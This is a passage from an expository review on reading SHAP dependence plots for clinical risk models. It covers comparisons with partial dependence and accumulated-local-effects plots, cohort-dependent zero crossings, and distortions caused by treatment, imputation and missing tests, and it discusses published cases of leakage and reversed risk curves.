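Several other charts also have a variable's value on the horizontal axis, and readers easily confuse them with SHAP dependence plots.

| Plot | What it draws | What it averages over | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP dependence plot | One dot per patient, at the patient's actual value | Background patients and orders of the variables | How one patient's prediction would change at other values |
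| Individual curves | One line per patient, across the whole range | Nothing | Which variable makes the lines differ, and which parts of a line are realistic |
| Partial dependence plot | One line | All patients, at every value | Differences between patients, and unrealistic combinations of values |
| Accumulated local effects | One line, built from small steps | Patients close to each value | Differences between patients |

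*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual curves, which plot the model's prediction for one patient as one variable changes and the rest of the record stays fixed. In the lactate example, changing lactate from normal to high raises the older patient's log-odds by 1.6 and the younger patient's by 1.0. The partial dependence plot averages the curves of all ten patients and rises by 1.3.

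That average can be badly misleading. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which a variable raised the outcome about half the time and lowered it just as steeply the rest of the time, depending on a third variable. They fitted boosted trees, which learned the pattern. The partial dependence plot was nearly flat, as if the variable did not matter, while the individual curves formed a clear X. To address this problem, Herbinger and colleagues developed an algorithm that splits the data into groups within which the variable has a similar effect on everyone, then draws a separate plot for each group.

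A SHAP dependence plot would not have been flat either, because it keeps the variation between patients that averaging removes. In the stroke data, Nohara and colleagues joined up the average SHAP values at each level of stroke severity and got almost the same line as the partial dependence plot. The dots around the line added the variation between patients at each level. Lundberg and colleagues' partial dependence plot for blood pressure similarly does not show that a reading of 180 counts for more in some people than in others.

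Individual curves have the advantage of showing directly how the model's prediction changes when a variable's value changes. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) compared the methods on a standard test function with two interacting variables. Both kinds of plot showed the interaction. But the SHAP plots did not make it obvious that neither variable had much effect when both were small, because SHAP values measure contributions to predictions rather than the effect of changing an input.

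Like marginal SHAP, partial dependence plots and individual curves can require predictions for unrealistic combinations of values, such as a very high creatinine with a normal urea. A flexible model has not been trained on such patients, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Averaging the predictions for patients who actually have a given creatinine would avoid this, but the resulting line would also reflect the other ways those patients differ.

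*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposed accumulated local effects to address both problems. The software divides the variable's range into narrow intervals. For each patient whose creatinine lies between, say, 1.0 and 1.2 mg/dL, it runs the model once at 1.0 and once at 1.2, leaving the rest of the record unchanged. It averages the differences between the two predictions within each interval, then adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest. Each patient's creatinine value changes only slightly, so the combinations of values stay fairly realistic. However, opposite effects within an interval still cancel out.

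The effect of this choice depends on the model and the data. *Explaining Models and Predictions*, an online tutorial, shows a partial dependence plot and accumulated local effects for a model that detects blood samples contaminated with saline. Both lines rise with chloride and differ only slightly. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) compares importance scores instead of plots. It found that scores based on accumulated local effects agreed with marginal Shapley scores when the model extrapolated reliably, and were more consistent from run to run when it did not.

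### Why the zero crossing is not a clinical threshold

Many clinical papers describe the value at which the dots cross the zero line as an "inflection point" or a "risk threshold". This value mainly reflects who is in the cohort, so it does not necessarily mark the point where a variable becomes dangerous.

In a linear model, a variable's SHAP values are proportional to its distance from the cohort's mean, so they are zero at the mean whatever the variable's weight. Suppose a model adds 0.05 to the log-odds for every year of age. In a cohort with a mean age of 50, a 60-year-old has a SHAP value of +0.5 for age. In a geriatric unit with a mean age of 78, the same person has a SHAP value of −0.9, although the model and the predicted risk have not changed. If the relationship is curved, the SHAP value is zero where the curve equals its average over the cohort, so the zero point still depends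 on the cohort but need not be at the mean.

*Development and validation of a prognostic prediction model for elderly patients* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts death among intensive-care patients aged 60 or over with sepsis and acute kidney injury. It reports "risk inflection points", where a variable's SHAP value crosses zero. The point for age is 78 years, close to the average of 77.9 among the 11,468 patients. The point for lactate is about 2 mmol/L, also close to the average of 2.1. For oxygen pressure in arterial blood, the point is about 200 mmHg and the average is 138, so that curve is far from straight. A pressure of 200 is about twice the normal level and can't be reached by breathing ordinary air, so it would make little sense as a treatment target. Zhang and colleagues warn against using any of these values as targets or thresholds. They also describe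 an 85-year-old whose SHAP value for age was −0.27 because of interactions with the patient's other values, so the crossing is not a dividing line even within their own cohort.

Other papers are less careful. In *Early risk stratification of sepsis-related liver injury via machine learning*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define risk thresholds as the points where the smoothed SHAP values cross zero, and suggest they could serve as "data-driven benchmarks for clinical vigilance". Their threshold for bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears, is about 0.75 to 0.80 mg/dL. The median in the training data was 0.70, and the diagnosis requires a level above 2. Between a quarter and a half of the patients had a level above 0.80, but only 5% later developed the liver injury.

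The baseline in that study was a predicted risk of 20%, about four times the actual rate, probably because the team had added artificial patients with liver injury to balance the training data. In such a model, a zero crossing is the bilirubin level above which bilirubin raises the prediction instead of lowering it, relative to an average that does not match the hospital's patients.

*An Artificial Intelligence based model for predicting long-term all-cause mortality*, a 2026 paper on deaths after heart attacks, uses SHAP to help set "optimal clinical thresholds". *Evaluating non-linear thresholds and synergistic interactions in the comorbidity of preoperative insomnia*, on agitation after anaesthesia, suggests that a crossing at a cortisol level of about 400 nmol/L may mark a critical level of stress. It also says its SHAP plots show how the predicted risk changes when one variable moves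 and the others stay constant, which is what a partial dependence plot shows. By contrast, *An interpretable multimodal model for early prediction of delayed hematoma progression* lists cut-offs for ten variables in patients with brain contusions but labels them hypothesis-generating.

*Clinically Interpretable Biological Age Estimation Using CatBoost and SHAP* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule, rather than judgement by eye, to find where a variable's SHAP values cross zero. Its model estimates the age of 24,983 American adults from 44 variables, mostly blood tests. For each variable, the software averages the measurements of the 5% of people whose SHAP values are closest to zero. This puts the crossing at 13.4 mg/dL for blood urea nitrogen and 96.2 mg/dL for glucose.

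The rule makes the result reproducible, but the result still depends on the cohort. The model's baseline was 48.3 years, the participants' mean age, so 13.4 is roughly the level at which urea nitrogen neither raises nor lowers the estimate from that baseline. An older cohort would probably have a higher crossing. The rule can also fail on a U-shaped curve, which crosses zero twice, because the average may fall between the two crossings, where the SHAP values are not close to zero. Sun and colleagues say that their crossing values are neither reference ranges nor treatment thresholds.

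A bend in the curve is more informative than the point where it crosses zero. In an additive model, changing the background data moves the whole curve up or down but leaves its bends at the same blood pressures, so the rise in mortality at 120 to 140 mmHg does not depend on where zero is. But even a bend does not establish what pressure treatment should aim for. Lundberg and colleagues cite the SPRINT trial, which randomly assigned patients to a systolic pressure target of 120 or 140 mmHg. The lower target reduced cardiovascular disease but did not affect the progression of kidney disease, although long-term follow-up of an earlier trial had suggested a benefit. The kidney model's rise at 125 mmHg is therefore weak evidence that lowering a patient's pressure below 125 would protect the kidneys.

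## Which patterns in a plot point to treatment or record-keeping?

The kidney model's blood pressure curve at least bends in the direction doctors would expect. Some curves instead turn downwards just where patients are sickest. Effective treatment can cause this, and so can the way a hospital fills in its database.

### How treatment bends a risk curve

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood. A healthy level is around 1 mg/dL, and a high level suggests the kidneys are failing. In an invented example, the risk of death without treatment rises steadily from 10% at a creatinine of 2 mg/dL to 40% at 5 mg/dL. A treatment such as dialysis cuts each patient's risk by two-thirds, but doctors give it mainly to the patients with the highest levels.

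| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Underlying risk | Share treated | Observed risk | SHAP value (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 10% | −0.49 |
| 3 | 20% | 10% | 18.7% | +0.23 |
| 4 | 30% | 50% | 20% | +0.32 |
| 5 | 40% | 95% | 14.7% | −0.06 |

At 4 mg/dL, the untreated half of patients have a risk of 30% and the treated half 10%, so the observed risk is 20%. At 5 mg/dL, nearly everyone receives treatment, so the observed risk falls to 14.7% and the sickest patients look safer than the moderately ill. The last column gives SHAP values for a model that uses only creatinine and was trained on equal numbers of patients at each level. The value at 5 mg/dL is slightly negative, which means the model predicts slightly below-average risk for patients with severe kidney failure.

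The peak appears only because treatment becomes so much more common between 4 and 5 mg/dL. If doctors had treated 75% of the patients at 5 mg/dL, the observed risk would have been 20% at both levels and the curve would have flattened. If they had treated a smaller share, the curve would have kept rising, though less steeply than the underlying risk, and nothing in the plot would have looked odd.

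A strict rule makes the change in observed risk more abrupt. If doctors treated everyone at or above 4 mg/dL and nobody below, the observed risk would climb to almost 30% just under the cutoff and drop to 10% at it. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight versions of this process, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with either strict or loose use of a cutoff. The distorted curves showed two patterns, jumps and reversals of direction. Strict use of a cutoff tended to produce jumps, and loose use turned them into reversals.

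### Jumps and peaks in hospital data

Lengerich and colleagues then searched real records for both features. They used the Pittsburgh project's pneumonia data from 1987 and 1988, and three successive versions of the MIMIC intensive-care database, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. The MIMIC versions all come from the same Boston hospital and together span about three decades.

The team used boosted trees to build an additive model of mortality for each dataset. They trained each model on one variable at a time, in rotation, which makes it harder for a strong variable to absorb the effects of weaker ones. The models predicted about as well as neural networks and ordinary boosted trees. The team refitted them on 100 random resamples of the patients to see which details of a curve persisted across samples.

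A curve made from trees consists of many small steps, so the team needed a way to tell an important step from a trivial one. Their test for a jump replaces the step with a straight ramp between the neighbouring points and compares how well the two curves account for who died:

T = log-likelihood of the outcomes with the step − log-likelihood with the ramp

A large positive T means that an abrupt change fits the deaths better than a gradual one. The software finds reversals by calculating the sign of the slope at each point and locating where a run of rises is followed by a run of falls.

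Creatinine gave the clearest result. Among the pneumonia patients, risk peaked at about 3.5 mg/dL, and levels above 5 were associated with better survival. In MIMIC-IV, the newest version of the intensive-care data, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels. Two standard severity scores, APACHE II and SOFA, have a cutoff at 3.5 mg/dL. Nothing in the body should change at exactly that level, which isn't a round number in micromoles per litre (309), the unit many laboratories use. A turn in the plot at a round number or a guideline cutoff is therefore a reason to suspect a human decision.

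MIMIC-IV also records treatments, so the team could check who received dialysis. Use of continuous dialysis, a slow form for unstable patients, rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that dialysis and closer monitoring probably lowered the risk for patients with the worst results, and that more patients with moderate levels might benefit from the same care. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second needs to be tested in a trial because the patients who received dialysis may have differed from the others in many ways.

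Unequal access to dialysis may not fully explain why low creatinine raises the predicted risk. *Risk stratification for in-hospital mortality in sepsis-associated acute kidney injury patients* presents a boosted-tree model of patients who had all received continuous dialysis. Its SHAP dependence plot still shows the effect, which weakens or reverses at higher creatinine levels. Creatinine comes from muscle, so a low level may be a sign of muscle wasting. Doctors may also start dialysis at a low creatinine only when something else is badly wrong. A cohort of dialysis patients would then show this pattern even if low creatinine itself were harmless.

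Sodium shows a similar pattern. The healthy range is 135 to 145 mEq/L (milliequivalents per litre), and in all three versions of MIMIC the risk of death rose on either side of it. But the risk began to fall above 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The treatment records show that water and electrolyte replacement was used more from about 150, where sodium excess is classed as moderate rather than mild. A model that learned this curve would assign a lower risk to a patient with dangerously high sodium than to one at the upper edge of normal.

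In the pneumonia data, risk rose quickly as blood urea nitrogen increased from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stayed level up to 80. Treatment that began at around 40 and offset the growing danger could produce this plateau. The step was sharper for men than for women, whose risk rose gradually from 30 to 50. The team suggest that doctors applied the cutoff more strictly to men, but they had no treatment records for these patients. In the oldest MIMIC data, risk rose steeply from 20 to 35 mg/dL and then levelled off, but most of that rise is gone in later versions. Steps in the age curve at 50, 55 and 60 have also smoothed out, although one at 80 remains. A person's health doesn't change abruptly at a round age, so these steps are fairly good evidence that age was influencing decisions about care.

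The pneumonia patients' risk rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg, and Lengerich and colleagues attribute this jump to a treatment rule too. But an effective treatment that started at 80 should lower the risk of patients below the cutoff, as in the invented example. The rise could equally be physiological, because organs begin to fail when blood pressure is too low to supply them.

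### Why a SHAP dependence plot would show the same curve

All the curves in that study came directly from additive models, and none of them was a SHAP plot. They are still relevant because, as explained earlier, marginal SHAP values trace an additive model's own curves. The reason lies in the form of the model:

log-odds = b₀ + f₁(creatinine) + f₂(age) + f₃(sodium) + …

While creatinine is unknown, marginal SHAP uses the average of f₁ over the background data. Once creatinine is known, it uses f₁ at the patient's own creatinine value. The output therefore changes by f₁(patient's creatinine) minus the average of f₁, regardless of which other variables are already known. Averaging over the orders in which variables become known leaves this difference unchanged, so a peak in the f₁ curve at 3.5 mg/dL appears at the same value in the plot.

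Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that this holds for marginal SHAP even when the variables are strongly correlated. For conditional SHAP, the variables must be independent. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proves a matching result for boosted trees that covers both versions of TreeSHAP, and shows that only the plotted variable needs to be additive.

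Most boosted risk models do contain interactions, and then the match is only approximate. Bordt and von Luxburg show that SHAP splits interactions of any size evenly, as it did with lactate and age:

SHAP value = the variable's own curve + ½ of each two-variable interaction + ⅓ of each three-variable interaction + …

Interactions between variables can obscure signs of treatment or record-keeping in a SHAP plot. Mayer trained two models on about 82,000 insurance claims for workplace injuries. In the first, which had no interactions, the SHAP plots ran exactly parallel to the partial dependence plots. The second allowed interactions for every variable except the date and the worker's sex. Only those two variables' plots still matched, and the dots for the others scattered vertically. If creatinine's effect on a hospital model's prediction depended on urine output, a treatment peak might look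 like a broad hump of scattered dots, and a small jump could disappear into the scatter.

### Peaks, valleys and thin data

Many curves also change direction for ordinary medical reasons. Both low and high sodium are dangerous, so the sodium curve should fall towards the healthy range and rise again beyond it. Lengerich and colleagues therefore treat valleys and peaks differently, and their software reports only the peaks. A valley usually marks a healthy range. A peak in the middle of a curve means that patients with a more extreme value appear to be safer, which is hard to explain by disease alone and suggests hidden treatment. The creatinine curve for the pneumonia patients has a valley at 1 mg/dL and a peak at 3.5 mg/dL.

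The rule is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but a peak can also arise by chance. Lengerich and colleagues caution that some apparent jumps may reflect sparse data, and they use resampling to detect them. If part of a curve is based on only a few patients, its shape changes between resamples and the confidence band widens.

The choice of model also affects the shape of a curve, so resampling does not catch everything. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of additive model on MIMIC-II. Tree-based models showed dips in risk at systolic pressures of about 175, 200 and 225 mmHg, which they attribute to doctors treating more aggressively above those levels. Spline models, which fit smooth curves, showed no dips but predicted almost as well.

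A simulation in the same paper weakens the treatment explanation. Chang and colleagues kept the real patients' measurements but replaced their outcomes with simulated ones generated from a smooth blood pressure curve. The tree-based models still showed an abrupt jump at 225 and a drop at 175, so two of the three supposed treatment effects appeared without any treatment effect in the simulated curve. The models averaged over many resamples, but this did not remove the false steps. Someone who finds a jump in a tree model could run the same simulation on their own data to see whether the jump appears even when the true curve is smooth.

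### Spikes where software filled in a value

Missing data can produce even sharper patterns in a plot than treatment does. Many models need a number for every variable, so developers often impute missing values, or fill them in with an estimate. The simplest estimate is the average of the recorded values.

*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) shows how filling in missing values with the average affected the P/F ratio in MIMIC-II. The ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe, and a low value means that the lungs are working poorly. In the paper's additive model, risk falls steadily as the ratio rises, as it should, except for a deep, narrow dip at about 323. Staff had measured the ratio in only 40% of patients, mostly those whose breathing worried them. The other 60% were assigned that group's average,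 323.6, so the model correctly learned that patients with exactly this value tend to survive.

The dip barely affects the model's accuracy, since most patients at 323 are low-risk. But it endangers the few whose measured ratio is 323. Their lungs are impaired, yet the model gives them the same low risk as patients whom nobody thought it necessary to test. Editing the curve cannot fix this, because both groups have the same value.

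The dip is also an exception to the rule about valleys, since it does not reflect a healthy range. A healthy range covers many neighbouring values, while an imputation artefact affects a single value, usually the mean or median. Filling in missing values with the mean leaves the mean unchanged, so anyone with the completed data can calculate where such a dip would appear. In a SHAP dependence plot, the patients with imputed values form a vertical column of dots. Thousands of overlapping dots can look like a few dozen, which is another reason to put a histogram along the axis.

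Chen and colleagues automated the check with a program that measures how sharply each curve bends at every point, flags the most extreme 5% or so, and warns if the point at the variable's mean is among them. It warned about 4 of the 13 continuous variables in MIMIC-II, including heart rate, whose spike the team had not noticed by eye.

This kind of check needs many patients. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment that planted a similar error in income data by replacing the ages of 10% of high earners with the average of 38. A program trained to detect the error could do so using SHAP values or the curves of an additive model. Its accuracy dropped when it was given ten or fewer people, so a clinician looking at explanations one patient at a time may well miss an artefact that is obvious in a full plot.

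More advanced imputation removes the spike but may leave the problem. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements, one using random forests and the other averaging the most similar patients. Both learned from patients whose ratio staff had measured, who were sicker, and filled in ratios that the team considered too low. This mixed healthy people with patients who had poor lungs and lowered the predicted risk over the whole range from 0 to 800, with no single dip for a reader to notice. The team assume that the true values were near 1,000, which seems too high, as a healthy person breathing ordinary air has a ratio of about 400 to 500. But any estimates that were too low would cause the distortion. The same methods also covered the urea curve with small spikes.

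A smooth model can also hide the artefact. Chang and colleagues found the P/F dip in the same database, though at a ratio of 332. The spline model could not bend sharply enough to follow the dip, so it underestimated the risk for everyone with a ratio from 300 to 600. Its curve is wrong for more patients than the jagged one, even though it looks more natural.

The choice of imputation method affects SHAP values. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compared several methods in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* and found that the one with the most accurate predictions did not always give SHAP values closest to those from complete data. They also found that training boosted trees directly on data with missing values could change the SHAP values considerably. If a suspicious pattern in a plot disappears when a developer retrains the model with a different imputation method,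 the imputation probably caused it.

### Gaps and steps at the limits of a recording rule

Staff sometimes record a measurement only if it is abnormal. In a pneumonia dataset that Chen and colleagues examined, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate, and the database listed theirs as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125 beats per minute, a range that includes every normal heart rate. The additive model joined the abnormally low and high rates with a flat line that added 0.22 to the log-odds. At zero, where patients with normal heart rates were recorded, its contribution was −0.04. If another hospital entered a true heart rate of 80, the model would wrongly raise the patient's predicted risk.

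A SHAP dependence plot would make this fault harder to see. An additive model's curve covers the whole range of heart rates, so the implausible plateau is visible. A SHAP plot has dots only where there are patients, so it would show a column at zero, some dots below 38, some above 125, and nothing between 38 and 125 to indicate what the model predicts there. Such a gap is a warning, and running the model on a few made-up patients with normal heart rates would show what it predicts for them.

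The edges of such a gap are the limits of the recording rule and may have no medical meaning. Similarly, if a laboratory reports every result above some ceiling as the ceiling itself, moderately and extremely ill patients share one value, and the curve may end in a step.

### Low risk where nobody ordered a test

Doctors order tests because something worries them, so the existence of a test result is informative whatever its value. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this for 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, having an order on file was associated with three-year survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. For example, patients with a white blood cell count on file had 45% higher odds of death than patients without one.

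The time of a test can predict a patient's survival better than its result does. Among patients with a normal white cell count whose blood was tested at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among those tested at 4 pm even when the count was abnormal, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Few people have blood taken at 4 am unless they are already in hospital and unwell. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved on predictions from age, sex and race.

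Some developers mark a missing test with an impossible value, such as −1, instead of estimating it. In a dependence plot, the untested patients then form a separate column at the far left, usually below the zero line. The column can sit higher when untested patients are at greater risk. Agniel and colleagues found that having a test ordered was associated with better survival for 22 of the tests, including cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors mostly order at routine check-ups.

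If tests were missing purely by chance, the untested patients would be no different from the rest and their column would lie close to zero. Chen and colleagues built a statistical test for additive models on this idea. In simulated data, it gave a false positive in at most 8% of datasets where values were missing purely by chance, and it detected the problem in about nine in ten datasets where missingness depended on the patients' other characteristics. In models they trained to predict which values would be missing, urea was more often absent when a patient's temperature was between 36 and 37.5°C, presumably because doctors saw less need for a blood test.

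A column that lies away from zero shows that the model uses the absence of a test, but the plot attributes the effect to the test's result. An unmeasured lactate coded as −1, for example, still receives a SHAP value for lactate. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, prove that hospital records alone cannot separate the two influences if doctors' decisions to order the test depend on the level it would have found. The levels in untested patients are unknown, and no analysis of tested patients can recover them. Comparing hospitals does not separate the two influences either. In one of the paper's worked examples, outcomes for patients with the same recorded data differ by 9.6 percentage points between two sites, even though the disease works the same way at both.

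This kind of pattern can become dangerous once a model is in use. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a deployed intensive-care model, BEACON, that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Its risk scores fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the laboratory data went out of date, because the model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A clinician could easily have mistaken the falling scores for improvement in the patient. Before deployment, the developers had looked for this problem by resampling their test data to even intervals, but found only a minor effect.

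## What have SHAP plots exposed in real clinical models?

SHAP has helped several teams find faults in clinical models before anyone used them on patients. The clue usually came from a ranking of variables, because the faults were strong enough to put the variables involved at the top. Researchers have more often found reversed associations, like the one for asthma, by other means, or have given them a medical explanation and left them in the model.

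### Leaks that a ranking brought to light

A variable leaks the outcome if it contains information that would not be available when making a real prediction, such as a note that already gives the diagnosis. In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on American health records to predict who would develop a disease within three years. For each model, a clinician reviewed the variables with the largest total SHAP values across 5,000 patients and suggested changes. The team then retrained the model and repeated the review until the clinician was satisfied.

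In the model for high blood pressure, the list included drugs that treat the condition. Some people had prescriptions for these drugs but no recorded diagnosis, and many of them presumably already had high blood pressure. The team removed these people and retrained the model. Its AUC went from 0.924 to 0.922, so nobody would have suspected a problem from the AUC alone.

The same review could easily have missed a pattern like the one for asthma. The team apparently summed signed SHAP values, so a variable that lowered the predicted risk would have ranked at the bottom of the list, where the clinician would not have seen it.

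Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, sorted 1,121 children at an Indian hospital into four respiratory diagnoses, one of which was "wheeze". The team replaced diagnostic words in the doctors' notes with a neutral placeholder, but a SHAP ranking for a random forest still gave unusually high importance to the chest examination notes, which contained phrases such as "wheeze present". The team dropped these notes, and the final random forest gave the right diagnosis for 86% of the test children.

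A second leak may have remained. The paper's formula for missing measurements fills in the average among children with the same diagnosis. If the team applied it as written, the filled-in values would depend on the diagnosis the model is meant to predict, and a test that many children never had could look highly predictive. Serum bicarbonate, which doctors rarely measure in a child with a cold, is among the top predictors. This kind of leak attracts less suspicion than a note containing the word "wheeze", because bicarbonate is a plausible clinical predictor.

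In another case the problem was timing. *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* (Bogdan, Salim and colleagues, 2026) covers 108 patients in a Romanian intensive-care unit, 71 of whom died there. The SHAP values of a boosted-tree model were dominated by the highest level of breathing support a patient received in the first 72 hours, from an oxygen mask to a ventilator. More support meant a higher predicted risk. Of the 71 patients who died, 70 had needed a ventilator, compared with 4 of the 37 survivors. But the level of support a patient will need is not known on admission, so the variable should not be used for predictions made then.

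Bogdan and colleagues therefore made the models without this variable their main analysis. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.822 with admission data alone and 0.895 with changes in blood gases over 72 hours. At 72 hours it correctly classified 55 of the 71 deaths and 33 of the 37 survivors, compared with 66 and 37 for the version that included breathing support. In the boosted trees, importance shifted to blood oxygen, blood acidity and LDH, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases.

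The SHAP values added little here, since a simple table of support against outcome showed the same thing and the team had planned the comparison in advance. Even with the variable removed, the data still reflected other staff decisions. Blood gas results at 72 hours existed for 70% of the patients who died but only 43% of the survivors, some of whom had presumably left for an ordinary ward. A patient's blood oxygen also depends on how much oxygen they are breathing, which the dataset did not record.

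### Cancer models that learned the wrong direction

Importance rankings did not help find the problem in a model of bladder cancer. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained boosted trees on 435 patients from a British trial to predict whether the cancer would return. Doctors expect more advanced disease to return more often, but in the model a higher tumour stage usually lowered the predicted risk, as did carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive form of the disease. When the team worsened one variable at a time and left the rest of each patient's record unchanged, the predicted risk fell in 74% of tests for stage and 90% for carcinoma in situ.

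The team's beeswarm plot covered only the ten most important variables, and neither of these two was among them. A breakdown of one patient's prediction barely showed the fault either, because early stage added only half a percentage point to a predicted risk of 27%. The paper concludes that SHAP did not reveal the fault. That is true of the charts most papers publish, but the team's table of SHAP directions does show the reversal. The correlation between stage and its SHAP value was −0.85, so a dependence plot for stage would have sloped downwards.

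The model had learned a pattern that was present in the data. The cancer returned in 45% of patients at the earliest stage, 28% at the next stage and 19% of those whose stage was carcinoma in situ. Abbas and colleagues suspect that patients with advanced disease received more aggressive treatment, but the trial has no suitable variable for testing this. Some reversals were probably noise. Patients with more tumours had more recurrences, yet a higher number of tumours lowered the prediction in 20% of the tests. The team calculated that a model with 18 variables needed 1,454 patients.

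To repair the model, the team used monotonic constraints, which prevent the trees from lowering the predicted risk as a chosen variable gets worse. They constrained seven variables, and the AUC was 0.723, against 0.718 without constraints. But the model still did not learn that advanced cancer is more likely to return. The data showed the opposite trend, so the closest curve the constraints allowed was almost flat, and stage and carcinoma in situ fell to the last two places in the ranking.

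Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, found similar faults using partial dependence plots. Their models predicted ten-year survival for 85,432 American men who had surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Boosted trees and a neural network learned implausible but very different curves for cancer stage. Treatment patterns alone cannot easily explain the difference, since both models learned from the same data. The team asked clinicians which variables should push the prediction in only one direction, then constrained the boosted trees accordingly without losing accuracy.

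Some developers constrain their models from the start. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, a 2026 paper, describes a model in which higher creatinine can never lower the predicted risk of kidney injury and higher urine output can never raise it. These constraints prevent a reversed curve, but as a result, SHAP plots of the finished model cannot show whether the data contained a reversal.

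None of these repairs began with a SHAP dependence plot, and published examples of repairs that did are hard to find. The published record probably understates how useful the plots are, because a team that notices a reversed curve during development may fix the problem without reporting it.

### Following a model's errors over time

SHAP values can also show which variables are making a model's predictions worse. Lundberg and colleagues tried this with a model that used 2,185 variables to predict how long a patient would spend in the operating room. They had four years of data on 147,000 procedures, and they trained the model on the first year and ran it on the other three as if the hospital were using it.

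The method divides up the model's squared error instead of its prediction. For example, consider a procedure that takes 150 minutes. With everything else known and a single reference procedure as the background, the model predicts 120 minutes if the room is unknown and 130 if it is known. Knowing the room cuts the squared error from 900 to 400, a contribution of −500. If someone mislabels the room and the prediction drops to 110 minutes, the squared error rises to 1,600 and the room's contribution is +700. The software averages these contributions as it does for ordinary SHAP values, and plotting the results over time shows when a variable stops helping.

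To imitate a typical data fault, the team swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 for the last third of the data. The swap was not visible in the total error, presumably because most procedures took place in other rooms, but the plot for room 6 shifted clearly when the swap began.

The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had planted. The variable for general anaesthesia caused a spike in error early in the simulated deployment, which the team traced to a temporary configuration fault in the hospital's records system. The variable for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, reduced the error at first but gradually came to increase it. New technology and staffing had changed how long it took to perform ablation, a procedure that treats the condition.

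The two unplanned discoveries are good evidence that the method can find real faults, but the team was looking back over a complete record. A hospital monitoring 2,185 plots day to day would see some jump by chance. It would also need the true outcomes, which are available within hours for an operation but only after ten years for the prostate cancer model.

The method also works only for patterns that change. As long as asthmatic patients with pneumonia continue to receive prompt treatment, the asthma variable will keep reducing a model's error, and its plot will show no sign of a problem.

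### Surprises that stayed in the model

*Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality* (Stenwig, Salvi and colleagues, 2022) compared four models on the same patients from eICU, a database of American intensive-care units. About 10% of the patients died in hospital. For each variable, the team plotted the average SHAP value among patients with similar measurements, which gives a smoothed version of a dependence plot.

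| Model | AUC | Effect of a high temperature on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.871 | Lowers it |
| Adaptive boosting (another tree method) | 0.863 | Lowers it |
| Logistic regression | 0.855 | Lowers it, in a straight line |
| Naive Bayes (assumes that variables are independent among patients with the same outcome) | 0.816 | Raises it above about 38°C |

One patient had a temperature of 40.6°C, a dangerous fever. This was the second-strongest factor in favour of survival in both the random forest and the logistic regression. Naive Bayes, the least accurate model, was the only one whose risk curve rose at both low and high temperatures, as doctors would expect.

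Logistic regression can only fit a straight line, so if a low temperature is the stronger danger sign, the line slopes downwards and a fever looks protective. The two tree methods can fit curves, so their results need another explanation. Stenwig and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with medical theory and suggest that the algorithms, the choice of measurements and the data preparation all contribute, but they did not investigate the causes or change the models.

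In Nohara and colleagues' stroke model, a high ratio of albumin to globulin unexpectedly lowered the predicted risk of disability. Albumin may protect the brain after a stroke, but albumin itself had little importance in the model, so they doubted that this protection fully explained the result. They then found that the ratio's SHAP values correlated most closely with those of D-dimer, a sign of recent blood clotting. Few patients with a ratio above 1.5 had high D-dimer levels.

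The ratio may therefore partly stand in for clotting, but the team left the cause open and called for further analysis. The association could also be a chance finding, since the model had 1,714 variables and only 262 patients with a bad outcome. Data from a second hospital would help determine whether it is.

In *Acinetobacter baumannii complex-caused bloodstream infection in ICU during a 12-year period*, Xu, Chen and Zheng (2022) trained boosted trees to predict which of 188 Chinese intensive-care patients with a bloodstream infection would die within 48 hours, as 53 did. In the dependence plots, higher creatinine raised the predicted risk but higher blood urea nitrogen lowered it, although both rise when the kidneys fail. They call this unexpected and point out that urea also depends on nutrition, stress and bleeding, but they do not test this explanation. It is weak because bleeding raises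 urea and is itself dangerous, so it would hardly explain why a high level lowered the predicted risk.

The raw data also contradict the plot, since urea averaged 16.5 mmol/L in patients who died and 10.8 in survivors. The reversal therefore arose within the model, perhaps because creatinine and two severity scores carried much of the same information as urea.

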